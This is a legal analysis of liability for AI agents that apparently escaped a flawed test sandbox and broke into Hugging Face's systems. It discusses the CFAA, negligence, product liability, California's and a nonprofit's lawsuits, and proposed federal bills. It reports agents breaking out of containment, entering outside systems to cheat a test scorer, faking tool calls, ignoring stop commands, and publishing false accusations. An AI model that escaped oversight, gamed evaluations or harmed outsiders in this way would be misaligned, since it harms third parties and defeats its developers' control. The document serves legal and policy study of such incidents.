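Section 876(c) drops the knowledge requirement. It applies to someone who substantially assists another in "accomplishing a tortious result" and whose own conduct, considered separately, breaches a duty to the victim.

Anthropic's tests with Irregular are an example. According to Anthropic, neither company knew that the test environment was connected to the internet, so neither knowingly helped the other do anything wrong. But if each owed the outside organisations a duty to check the connection and carelessly failed to, § 876(c) could make each liable for the result of their combined carelessness.

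Section 876(c) adds little to negligence law. A plaintiff who can prove that a company breached its own duty, and that the breach caused the harm, can usually sue it for negligence without relying on anyone else's conduct. The section is most useful when two companies each insist that the other was the real cause.

Section 877 covers people who direct or permit another's wrong. Among other things, a person is liable if he

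- orders or induces conduct that he knows, or should know, would be wrongful if it were his own;
- lets another person act on his premises or with his equipment when he has reason to know that the other will do wrong;
- has control over someone who is likely to do harm, and carelessly fails to exercise it.

These rules would suit AI agents well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used OpenAI's equipment, and OpenAI could have stopped them. "Reason to know" means having information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. The June findings would count if they had reached whoever approved the restart, and so would the use of strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May. Training records that nobody had read would not count, because the test imposes no duty to look for more information.

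Both sections nevertheless refer to the wrongful conduct of "another", and *Taamneh* refers to aiding "another person". A court could extend § 877 to agents by analogy. It has more freedom to do this than with a criminal statute, because the Restatement is not legislation and the rule of lenity does not protect civil defendants from judge-made tort law.

There is little reason to draw this analogy, however. If an agent is a tool, the company that carelessly released it is the wrongdoer, and the victim does not need a rule about helping others. If a separate company deployed the agent, that company can be the "other" in both sections. The analogy would matter mainly if a court declined to treat the agent as a tool and also found that the deployer had no duty of its own.

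### Comparison with criminal aiding and abetting

The principal's wrong is easier to prove in a civil case because it need not be a crime. Knowledge is also easier to prove, because the standard of proof is lower and because under *Halberstam* a general awareness of illegal activity can be enough. Hamilton had to pay for a killing Welch committed during a burglary she did not know about. To convict her of aiding murder, a prosecutor would have had to show that she knew far more about what Welch was going to do.

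Assistance is harder to prove in civil cases, because the help must be substantial, whereas even slight help can make someone a criminal accessory. An American civil court might well decide that a husband who only says "oh goody" to a murder plan has helped too little. The difference rarely matters for suppliers of a model or scaffold, since an agent needs both to act, but it could protect a company that sold the deployer an hour of training or a minor plug-in.

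Civil plaintiffs also have less of an advantage over prosecutors on intent than they once did. In *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, the Supreme Court drew on criminal cases and looked for a defendant who takes part in order to make the wrong succeed. A plaintiff in federal court may therefore have to prove much the same state of mind as a prosecutor, though by a lower standard of proof. State courts that follow the wording of § 876(b) require a less culpable state of mind.

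Victims of hacking face a further difficulty under federal law, because the CFAA lets them sue "the violator" and does not mention people who helped. The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that courts should not read civil liability for aiding into a statute that does not mention it. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim under California's computer-crime law, which lets a computer's owner sue anyone who knowingly and without permission assists in providing a means of unlawful access. It would still have to prove knowledge, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's staff knew about the attack before it ended.

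## Testing the company's own fault under existing law

On the known facts, no accessory rule makes OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody else committed a wrong that OpenAI could have encouraged, joined or helped. A prosecutor or victim could instead bring a case over OpenAI's own conduct, which would not require a second wrongdoer. However, the CFAA requires an intention that nobody at OpenAI has been shown to have had, and the main civil claims require careless conduct, a defective product or a threat to the public.

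### The offences in the hacking statute

Several CFAA offences might fit an agent's break-in. They apply to a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer on the internet.

| Part of § 1030 | Conduct | State of mind | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | The agents took private code, but no evidence shows that an employee intended the access |
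| (a)(4) | Entering a computer to further a fraud and obtaining something of value | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | The agents wanted to fool a scorer, but no employee is known to have wanted to defraud anyone |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission, intentional damage | Needs no access, but no employee is known to have wanted damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access, reckless damage | Fair evidence of recklessness, none of intentional access |
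| (a)(5)(C) | Entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access only | The same obstacle |

The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. According to Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Hugging Face said it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. A prosecutor could probably prove damage from that.

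Section 1030(a)(5)(B), which gets the most attention because it contains the word "recklessly", accepts recklessness only for the damage. The defendant must also have entered someone else's computer intentionally and without authorisation. A man who logs in to a hospital's server with a stolen password to look around, and runs a scan that he knows might crash it, is guilty if it crashes. If he instead tests the scanner on his own network, ignoring a warning that the network is leaky, and the scanner crashes the hospital's server, he is not guilty under this section. He was just as reckless about the damage, but he did not mean to enter the hospital's computers.

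### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He wanted it to spread unnoticed and expose weak security. Before installing itself on a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris expected some administrators to make their computers falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to install itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would run this check. Copies piled up, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

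A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It held that "intentionally" in an earlier version of the damage provision applied to the access, not the damage, so it did not matter that Morris had never wanted to crash anything. Today's § 1030(a)(5)(C) works in much the same way.

The decision rules out two arguments that OpenAI might otherwise make, because Morris was guilty even though he did not choose the individual machines and nobody directed the worm after he released it. But he wanted the worm to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack exercises on OpenAI's own machines and had built a sandbox, though a flawed one, to keep them there. *Morris* would be a much better precedent if he had written the worm for a closed laboratory network, learned that the network had a faulty connection to the outside, and run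 it anyway, but no court has decided such a case.

The judges also recounted why the statute says "intentionally". Congress substituted that word for "knowingly" in 1986, partly to protect people who access someone else's files by mistake, and a Senate committee explained that the access should be the person's conscious objective. This history makes it harder for a prosecutor to prove intention from statistics. A manager who launches 10,000 agents may be practically certain that one will escape, but the escape is hardly his objective if he would much rather prevent it. The prosecutor's argument might still succeed, because criminal courts often treat practical certainty as intention.

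### Why lawyers disagree about recklessness

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a plausible case against a company in OpenAI's position. They suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, disable its safeguards and leave it a restricted link to the internet. They cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case in which a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car's system. The court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche meant to send the update to the car, just as Morris meant the worm to reach other computers.

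Above the Law reached the opposite view on recklessness in July, after finding nearly every other element of a CFAA offence in OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI had tried to contain its models, and testers normally remove safeguards to measure how well a model can hack. On this view, the exercise resembled a crash test, and it is not a crime to remove a car's brakes for one. The comparison helps OpenAI less now that it has disclosed the earlier warnings, because a carmaker whose test car has gone through the fence should find out why before the next run. OpenAI made repairs, but it restarted the tests two days after its staff discovered the takeover.

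*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who formerly headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not look to the CFAA for these incidents. The department's charging policy, which Johnson quotes, supports him because it requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff did not know of any access to Hugging Face.

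Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim ignorance. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks another is at least "knowing". This is a good argument about recklessness, since each disclosure makes the danger harder to overlook. It is less persuasive about access, because the statute requires an intention that these agents enter that company's servers, which is different from knowing that agents sometimes break out.

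Bailey's reading of the statute is therefore the better one, although recklessness better describes what went wrong. A prosecutor could reconcile the two with evidence that someone at OpenAI recognised the intrusion while it was happening and chose to let it continue. From then on, the company would have been knowingly using its own machines to enter Hugging Face's computers.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. That includes "employing AI agents" to take data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The risk of an investigation may well have risen, but an executive order cannot remove an element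 of an offence. The Hugging Face agents also sought the data to cheat on a test, which is not a crime.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to lower a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. A company accused of recklessness can use these records to defeat the allegation if they show sensible precautions. But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so the same records can also prove the allegation by showing that the company knew about it.

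### Whose intention counts as the company's

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something resembling an indictment with a confession attached. He is right about the conduct. The substitution matters because, under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work.

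The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this rule for corporate crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after railway managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. If a junior OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test result, OpenAI could be guilty even if its directors had forbidden the break-in. An AI agent is not legally an employee, so prosecutors need a person who committed the offence. Diamantis, however, would treat some algorithms as if they were employees.

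Knowledge at a large company is often scattered. One team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in May, and another identified a message board in June. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew when a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been wary of this approach. Even if a court adopted it, it would show only that OpenAI knew the agents were dangerous and the sandbox unreliable, not that it intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

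English law has traditionally attributed a crime to a company through someone senior enough to count as its directing mind. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed that rule for listed economic crimes by making a company guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing all or a substantial part of the business. Hacking is not a listed crime, but legislation introduced in 2025 extends the senior manager rule to offences generally, so an analyst must check whether the extension was in force on the date of the conduct. An on-call engineer who knowingly let an attack continue could make her employer guilty in the United States, but she would probably be too junior to do so in England. If a head of research made the same decision, the company could be guilty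 in both countries.

### Officers who had the power to prevent a violation

In one part of American criminal law, a manager can be guilty without intending or even knowing about the violation. Joseph Dotterweich was president of a small company that bought, relabelled and shipped drugs, some of which were misbranded or below strength. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). It reasoned that Congress had put the burden on people in a position to protect the public, because customers could not protect themselves.

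*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The government had earlier warned him about the company's Philadelphia warehouse, and the Court considered that warning relevant because it gave Park notice that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

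OpenAI's incident leaders say they did not appreciate what their own responders had found in June. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, that would be no excuse if they had the authority to stop the tests. But the *Park* rule comes from food and drug legislation, which creates a misdemeanour with no mental element. Congress has since written responsible corporate officers into other statutes, such as the Clean Water Act, but not into the CFAA, and a court could not add the rule to offences that require intentional access.

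### Civil claims and the three roles

Civil claims mostly avoid the question of intention. They differ in whom they reach.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Model developer | Scaffold builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused foreseeable harm | Poor training or safeguards, ignored warnings | Missing limits, logs or approval steps | Careless launch or monitoring |
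| Product liability | A defect in a product that a business supplied | Possible if it supplies the model commercially | Possible if it supplies the scaffold commercially | Unlikely, unless it also sells the agent |
| § 1030(g) | A CFAA violation, and usually losses of at least $5,000 | Only if its staff intended the access | Only if its staff intended the access | Only if its staff intended the access |
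| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | Possible if its conduct endangers the public at large | Possible, but harder for one builder among many | Possible for large or repeated operations |

### Negligence

OpenAI's restart of the tests fits negligence better than any criminal offence. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and caused foreseeable harm as a result. If the June findings never reached the person who approved the restart, that is evidence of carelessness, because a reasonable company would have passed them on. Under respondeat superior, the company is liable for whichever employee was careless.

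If the developer, scaffold builder and deployer were separate companies, a court would judge each on what it controlled. A developer might be careless if it ignored training records that show agents probing their surroundings, and a scaffold builder might be careless if it let an agent run any command without approval. Carelessness is usually easiest to prove against the deployer, because the deployer decides when to launch the agent and whether anyone is watching it. A jury can divide the blame between defendants, as it might between Anthropic and Irregular.

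The victim may struggle to recover damages because of the kind of loss it has suffered. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses that lost customers when residents moved away from a leaking gas field could not recover purely economic losses in negligence. Much of a hacked company's loss is staff time and consultants' fees. Hugging Face would argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its systems, but courts have not settled when altered data counts as damaged property.

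OpenAI could also point out that Hugging Face's own systems had flaws and that some of its users had left credentials exposed. In California this reduces damages but doesn't defeat the claim. If Hugging Face lost $2 million and a jury gave it 20 per cent of the blame, it would recover $1.6 million.

California generally does not let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed the problem afterwards, since that would discourage repairs. OpenAI's new monitoring is such a fix, so a plaintiff may find it hard to use as evidence. A court might admit OpenAI's published finding that ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions made attacks far rarer, because that finding is an analysis rather than a repair.

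### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the product causes, even if the company took care. A product may be defective in its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. Injured bystanders can sue as well as customers, so someone whose files an agent destroys is not barred from suing merely because they never bought the agent.

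American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but they have become more open to the idea in cases about chatbots. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suicide case against Character.AI, let several claims proceed on allegations about design and foreseeability without deciding whether the chatbot was a legal person. Plaintiffs now routinely plead such claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists strict liability and negligence claims, both for defective design and for failure to warn.

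The theory suits an agent that a customer bought. If the Davos agent had no spending cap, Sebastian Heyneman might argue that this was a design defect, though his loss was purely financial and courts usually leave such losses to contract law. The theory is harder to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because strict liability covers products that a business puts on the market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold. The rest ran on a model that OpenAI does sell, but without the product's safeguards.

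When three companies are involved, the model is usually one component of the finished agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that sells a general-purpose model through an API can therefore argue that the defect was in the scaffold when the missing safeguard was an approval step. That argument is much weaker if the developer's engineers helped design the agent.

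European law is clearer because an EU directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable without fault if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts may consider the product's ability to learn after release. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a claim can reach both the scaffold builder and the model developer. A deployer that substantially modifies an agent outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer. Developers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt.

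The directive also helps victims who cannot find out how the system works. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

But only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. If an agent wiped a family's photographs, the loss would be covered. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. Heyneman's lost euros are not covered either, and an attack on Scott Shambaugh's reputation would be covered only if it had made him ill.

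### Suing under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA violation sue the violator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue under it on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. But the plaintiff must still prove a violation, and every likely one requires intentional access or intentional damage. The lower civil standard of proof does not help without evidence of either. Hugging Face could easily show losses of $5,000, since the costs of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems count.

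The last sentence of § 1030(g) is even less promising for victims, because it bars any claim under that subsection "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A developer or scaffold builder accused of making an unsafe agent would rely on it. The bar applies only to claims under the CFAA, so the victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

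### California's suit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a statute that lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance.

In its complaint, California calls the intrusion "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and says it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state also cites incidents at the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government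 websites. In some other incidents, according to the state, agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. The state need not find an individual victim willing to sue. California's best precedent may be *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The manufacturers later settled for $305 million. Courts in other states have been less receptive, and Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

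OpenAI can argue that its agents broke into particular private systems and did not interfere with a public right. It can also argue that a judge has nothing left to abate, because it has stopped the tests in question and improved its safeguards. The 80 incidents matter most in answering that second argument, because if OpenAI keeps losing control of its agents, the danger is continuing even though the Hugging Face attack is over. The strength of this answer largely depends on what "lost control" covers, since an agent that ignored a stop command inside a sealed sandbox is a poor example of danger to the public.

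The unfair competition claim covers OpenAI's public statements as well as its tests. California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but did not provide them. To prove deception, the state would compare those statements with OpenAI's internal practice, and would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed want the Federal Trade Commission to bring similar cases nationally.

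California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for the company, if the court counted each of 80 incidents, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. Judges have considerable discretion over the count and are unlikely to choose a number unrelated to the harm. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than any likely penalty.

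OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a negligence case, the fact that other laboratories have identified the same challenge would not be a complete answer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners at fault for not having radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires.

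### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit based in New York, had sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. It asks for an injunction and legal fees but no damages. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting.

LASST relies mainly on California's computer-crime statute, Penal Code § 502. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused access to them, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

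That allegation is the weak part of the case, because no public evidence supports actual knowledge of the attack or wilful blindness to it. LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. The Unfair Competition Law, under which LASST is suing, covers "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones, so a judge could accept this argument without finding that anyone knew about the attack.

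LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. This argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's highest court held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided that the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about AI incidents is part of LASST's normal work.

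The injunction might achieve less than its supporters hope. One of its terms would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. OpenAI could obey that term and still carelessly let agents escape, as seems to have happened in July. An order to keep internet connections closed and monitor the logs would address the problem more directly, though a judge would need technical help to write and enforce it.

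OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". By early December, no ruling on whether either LASST's or California's claims could proceed had been reported.

Neither plaintiff appears to have pleaded aiding and abetting. California's caption cites only nuisance and unfair competition, and the violations Bot Mutiny lists from LASST's complaint are all things OpenAI allegedly did itself. This is sensible because, although Penal Code § 502 has a provision on assisting someone else's unlawful access, OpenAI ran its own agents, and a claim that it helped them would only raise the question of whether the agents can commit a wrong. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, which does not concern autonomous agents, takes a different approach, with ten counts that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety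 risks* (2026).

### What AB 316 removes

LASST also cites AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Under this law, a civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law plainly covers developers and deployers. A scaffold builder that doesn't modify the model probably still counts as using it, because its software calls the model at every step.

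Lee and colleagues explain that the law still allows other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, and does not create strict liability. OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents chose Hugging Face on their own, but it can still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, that Hugging Face was partly to blame, or that no employee knew.

The last of these matters most to LASST because section 502 makes knowledge part of the plaintiff's case. If LASST cannot prove knowledge, OpenAI wins without raising any defence that AB 316 could remove. LASST might reply that the agents knew what they were doing, and that a company which cannot blame its agents should not be able to disown their knowledge either. But AB 316 only removes a defence, and the legislature did not write a rule attributing an agent's knowledge to the company. AB 316 will probably make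 more difference in negligence cases, where defendants would otherwise tell juries that an agent's free choice broke the chain of causation between their carelessness and the harm.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

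### Agents that drift from their task

*The Phantom Agent*, a paper by Gervais and Nay from a Stanford law centre, proposes going further than AB 316 by letting courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. According to Lee and colleagues, the paper would have courts consider five factors: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it pursued its goal past obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was operating. A court would then attribute the conduct to a developer, deployer or other party, without making the agent a legal person.

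The Hugging Face agents would score highly on most of these factors. Nobody told them to attack the company, they persisted for days, and some faked tool calls. They were also running in a hacking exercise without the usual filters. Only the factor about winning trust has little bearing. If a court applied this approach to § 502, it might supply the knowledge that LASST's argument is missing.

The first factor counts against the company when the agent strays furthest from what the company asked for. This makes sense as a test of whether the agent behaved like someone acting intentionally, but it is a strange reason to conclude that the company acted intentionally. Gervais and Nay can answer that an employer is liable for an employee's intentional wrong even if the employer forbade it. But the limits of that rule matter most when the employee has stopped doing the employer's work.

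Yao bases a framework on those limits. An employer usually remains liable when a delivery driver stops for coffee (a "detour") but not when the driver goes to another city to visit a friend (a "frolic"). Yao would treat an agent that abandons its assigned goal as being on a frolic. The user would no longer be liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer would be strictly liable for designing a system that could abandon its goal without checking back.

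If an agent keeps its goal but chooses harmful means, Yao would apply the law on independent contractors, under which a client is not normally liable for how the contractor does the work. A user who asked only for meetings in Davos would therefore not automatically be liable for a sponsorship deal the agent arranged. Liability would tend to fall on whoever gave the agent its tools without adequate limits, often the scaffold builder.

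Yao also describes an agent design that would meet a standard of reasonable care. The agent should ask for confirmation before a high-risk act, show how certain it is of its advice, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A user who knowingly switches on a fully autonomous mode may bear more of the blame, but vague consent to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that lets an agent publish false accusations.

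The analogy with employment is imperfect. When a driver is on a frolic, the victim can still sue the driver, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so Yao moves the liability to the developer. This may be good policy, since the developer can improve the design and spread the cost over its customers, but the old doctrine does not require it. Excusing the user completely would also be a mistake, because a deployer that ignored an alert has itself been careless, whether or not the agent was on a frolic.

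Shifting liability from user to developer would change nothing in the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was both. It could matter a great deal in Shambaugh's case. If the agent's attack on him counted as a frolic, his claim under Yao's rule would be against a developer, but the operator had used models from several companies and a free scaffold. An ordinary negligence claim against the operator, for letting the agent publish without reading its output first, would still be simpler.

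## Judging the statutes proposed to fill the gap

A company that carelessly lets its AI agents break into a stranger's computers has probably committed no federal crime, because the CFAA requires someone to have intended the access. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this. None appears to have become law by early December, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still finds essential gaps, especially for model developers.

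An analyst can break a proposed rule into five parts: whom it covers, what conduct it punishes, what state of mind it requires, who has to prove each element, and what the penalty is. The CFAA's basic hacking offence covers any person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and obtains information. The prosecutor has to prove each element, and the penalty is a fine or prison. On the known facts, OpenAI escapes conviction because the offence requires intention, so a statute that only raised the penalties would not change its position.

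No new offence could apply to OpenAI's conduct in July 2026, because the U.S. Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Testing each proposal against the facts of the intrusion shows what would happen if a company did the same thing after the proposal became law.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" at which five witnesses testified. Paul Ohm, who compared the published reports on OpenAI to an indictment, dealt most directly with liability. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he thought the Federal Trade Commission and state tort law could already hold companies liable in civil court. He also saw a place for criminal law, but warned that hacking statutes require intent and that legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind.

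Ohm also wanted Congress to let victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The CFAA already allows victims to sue, so the change would matter only if they no longer had to prove that a human violated the Act. He proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

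Other witnesses spoke mainly about evidence. Chris Painter, the president of METR, called for more public disclosure of what models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees, and wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, asked for compulsory disclosure of incident logs to third parties. These measures would not make anyone liable, but they would help with proof, since almost everything known about OpenAI's warnings comes from OpenAI.

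Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described a model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Although this is good evidence of danger, it is weak evidence of a gap in the law, because the human attacker can be held liable as an ordinary principal.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans were less enthusiastic about new rules. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed competition with China. The day before, President Trump had announced safety commitments by AI companies that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. That policy depends on victims being able to win their lawsuits, and experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents.

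### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA and treat operators of agents differently from developers. An operator is whoever runs the agent, roughly the same as a "deployer".

The fullest account of the bill's fault standards is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face both if they knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also take legal action against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the hacking offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse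 Act (CFAA).

The standard for operators could mean two things. If an operator must know that the agent will cause damage, OpenAI would still escape liability, because nobody there is known to have expected an attack on an outside company. If an operator need only run the agent knowingly and be reckless about the damage, OpenAI could be liable for the restart on 7 July. Prosecutors would still have to show that whoever approved the restart saw the risk to outsiders, not just to OpenAI's own servers.

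The outcome changes more clearly under the developer standard. OpenAI was running the tests to measure how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they were capable of it. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI had a fair reason for removing the product filters, but it does not explain why nobody was watching the agents or why the tests resumed so soon after a takeover.

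Roll Call describes Hawley's plan a little differently, as liability for "reckless design" by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, which is the standard that "should have known" expresses. The training records that OpenAI had never read would help to prove only negligence.

If three different companies train the model, build the scaffold and deploy the agent, liability would depend heavily on who counts as the agent's developer. The company that trained the model could argue that it supplied only a component and that the scaffold builder is the developer. Drafters can avoid that argument by naming both companies in the statute. They would then need to specify which safeguards each is responsible for, since a scaffold builder cannot retrain a model and a model developer often cannot see what permissions a customer has granted.

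Murphy says executives could go to prison. Prison would be a severe penalty under a "should have known" standard, because federal law seldom imprisons people for negligence. Keeping that standard for damages and requiring recklessness for prison would be more defensible.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not bring a CFAA case on these facts, also told Johnson that amending the Act might not help, because such laws are meant to be technology-neutral. Congress could meet that objection by making it an offence to recklessly release any program, whether a worm or an AI agent, that enters other people's computers without permission.

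*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. It does not appear to have reached a vote. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discusses, is a separate bill.

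### The CLAIM Act and other civil proposals

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments before a member formally introduces a bill. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face was such a third party because the agents that attacked it were not working for it.

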